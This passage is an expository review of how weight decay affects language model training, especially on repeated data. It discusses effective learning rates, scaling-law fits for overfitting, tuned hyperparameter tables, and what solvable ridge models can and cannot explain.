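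The benefit of weight decay came from its effect on the effective learning rate, which for Adam is η/‖w‖. A run without weight decay, on a schedule that gave it the same effective learning rate as a run with weight decay, had the same loss curve from beginning to end. The match required 32-bit arithmetic. In the less precise 16-bit format that is standard for language models, the run without weight decay broke down midway, so weight decay also keeps training stable.

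If weight decay acts on learning speed, it should sometimes hurt, and it does. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models with a billion parameters, trained on a single pass over 96 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), learned faster without weight decay. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 increased the loss of single-pass models at every computing budget they tested.

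### Language models that reread their data

Good text is scarce, however, and computing power is growing faster than the amount of text. Some language models are therefore trained on the same text many times, which makes overfitting a concern again. D'Angelo and colleagues concluded that weight decay is never useful as an explicit penalty, but later experiments with repeated data suggest that this is too strong.

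Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens and for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their formula for the loss on new text is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/[U(1 + R)]ᵇ + P·R·N/U,

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The first three terms are an older law for fresh data and treat every repeated token as new. The last term is the cost of overfitting. It vanishes for a single pass and grows with the ratio of parameters to tokens, which plays the part of 1/α in the linear models.

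Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent. Stronger weight decay gives a higher loss after a single pass through the data, but with enough rereading the reduction in overfitting outweighs this. For 250 million tokens, the formula predicted that strong weight decay would become the better choice above about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that the formula recommended for each weight decay at 10¹⁹ operations. With weak weight decay, this was a model of 3 billion parameters that read the text twice and reached a perplexity of 23.1. With strong weight decay, it was a model of 1 billion parameters that read the text six times and reached 20.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

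Limiting the number of passes is a form of early stopping. Training had to stop after two passes with weak weight decay but could run for six with strong weight decay. Ridge regression behaves the same way, since gradient descent with a large enough penalty can continue without overtraining.

In other experiments, too, the usual weight decay was too weak for repeated text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) compared values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in models that predict the next token. Results improved steadily as weight decay rose to 0.5, and the models overfitted at 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text shrank steadily as weight decay increased.

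The effect can be large. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 257-million-parameter model repeatedly on 100 million tokens. Tuning the weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes lowered the loss on new text from 3.88 to 3.42. They also tested diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens and had seemed much better at learning from repeated text. At a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay the two kinds of model were about equal, so most of the reported advantage came from comparing diffusion models with under-regularised ones.

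In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) searched for the best settings at each model size, using 200 million tokens of web text. The last column of the table gives the product of two of these settings.

| Parameters | Passes | Learning rate | Best weight decay | Learning rate × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 0.0048 |
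| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |

One reading of these numbers comes from the linear model, where the best ridge penalty, σ²d/(nr²), is proportional to the number of weights if everything else stays the same. In line with this formula, the best weight decay doubles each time the model doubles from 150 to 600 million parameters, but it does not increase further at 1.4 billion. The other reading is that weight decay acts only through its product with the learning rate, in which case the last column should stay about constant. It varies by a factor of two, while the model size varies by a factor of nine.

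The search can't show which reading is right, because Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate at the same time as weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, but stronger weight decay then also changes the effective learning rate. The experiments show that strong weight decay reduces overfitting on repeated text, but not that it does so by limiting what the model can fit.

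### What a simple model can still explain

A solvable model contains one mechanism and shows what that mechanism can do alone, which is hard to see in a deep network, where many things change at once. The kernel model of random labels, for example, proves that fitting noisy labels need not hurt generalisation. Defenders of solvable models do not expect them to reproduce a deep network.

A second defence is that the form of a law can carry over to networks even when its constants do not. The best penalty for a sequence of MNIST tasks grew at the predicted rate, though its size was off by a constant factor. Kim and colleagues found that, with the usual weight decay, a language model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of passes. With tuned weight decay, the loss fell steadily with size. They note that this agrees with the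 theory of regression with more weights than examples, in which a tuned penalty removes double descent.

When the outputs of several separately trained models were averaged, the best settings for a large group used less weight decay and more passes over the training data than the best settings for a single model. Each member of the group therefore overfitted more than the best single model did. This fits the linear theory, in which averaging cancels part of the noise that each student has fitted, so a smaller penalty is needed.

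Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary language model on an extra task, predicting the next token when some earlier tokens were hidden at random, and used a small model to explain why this helps. In the small model, each sequence has one part that merely identifies it and another that carries a general pattern. A large student can fit the training set by relying almost entirely on the identifying part, and hiding tokens makes that part unreliable. The model predicts that larger students benefit more. In the experiments, which already used strong weight decay, the extra task reduced the loss on new text by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. This matches the predicted trend, but the model was too simple to predict the amounts.

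One weakness of this defence is that a trend can match a prediction for the wrong reason. Ridge regression predicts that larger models need more weight decay, and they did, but AdamW does not apply a ridge penalty. Fitted laws also have a limited range. Lovelace and colleagues can't confirm that their exponents hold for the largest models, and their formula does not allow for double descent.

D'Angelo and colleagues' experiment with the learning-rate schedule is a better test because it removed weight decay and reproduced its effect by the proposed mechanism alone. A similar experiment on repeated text would train without weight decay while matching the effective learning rate of a strongly decayed model. If the overfitting returned, weight decay would be acting more like the penalty in the ridge models.
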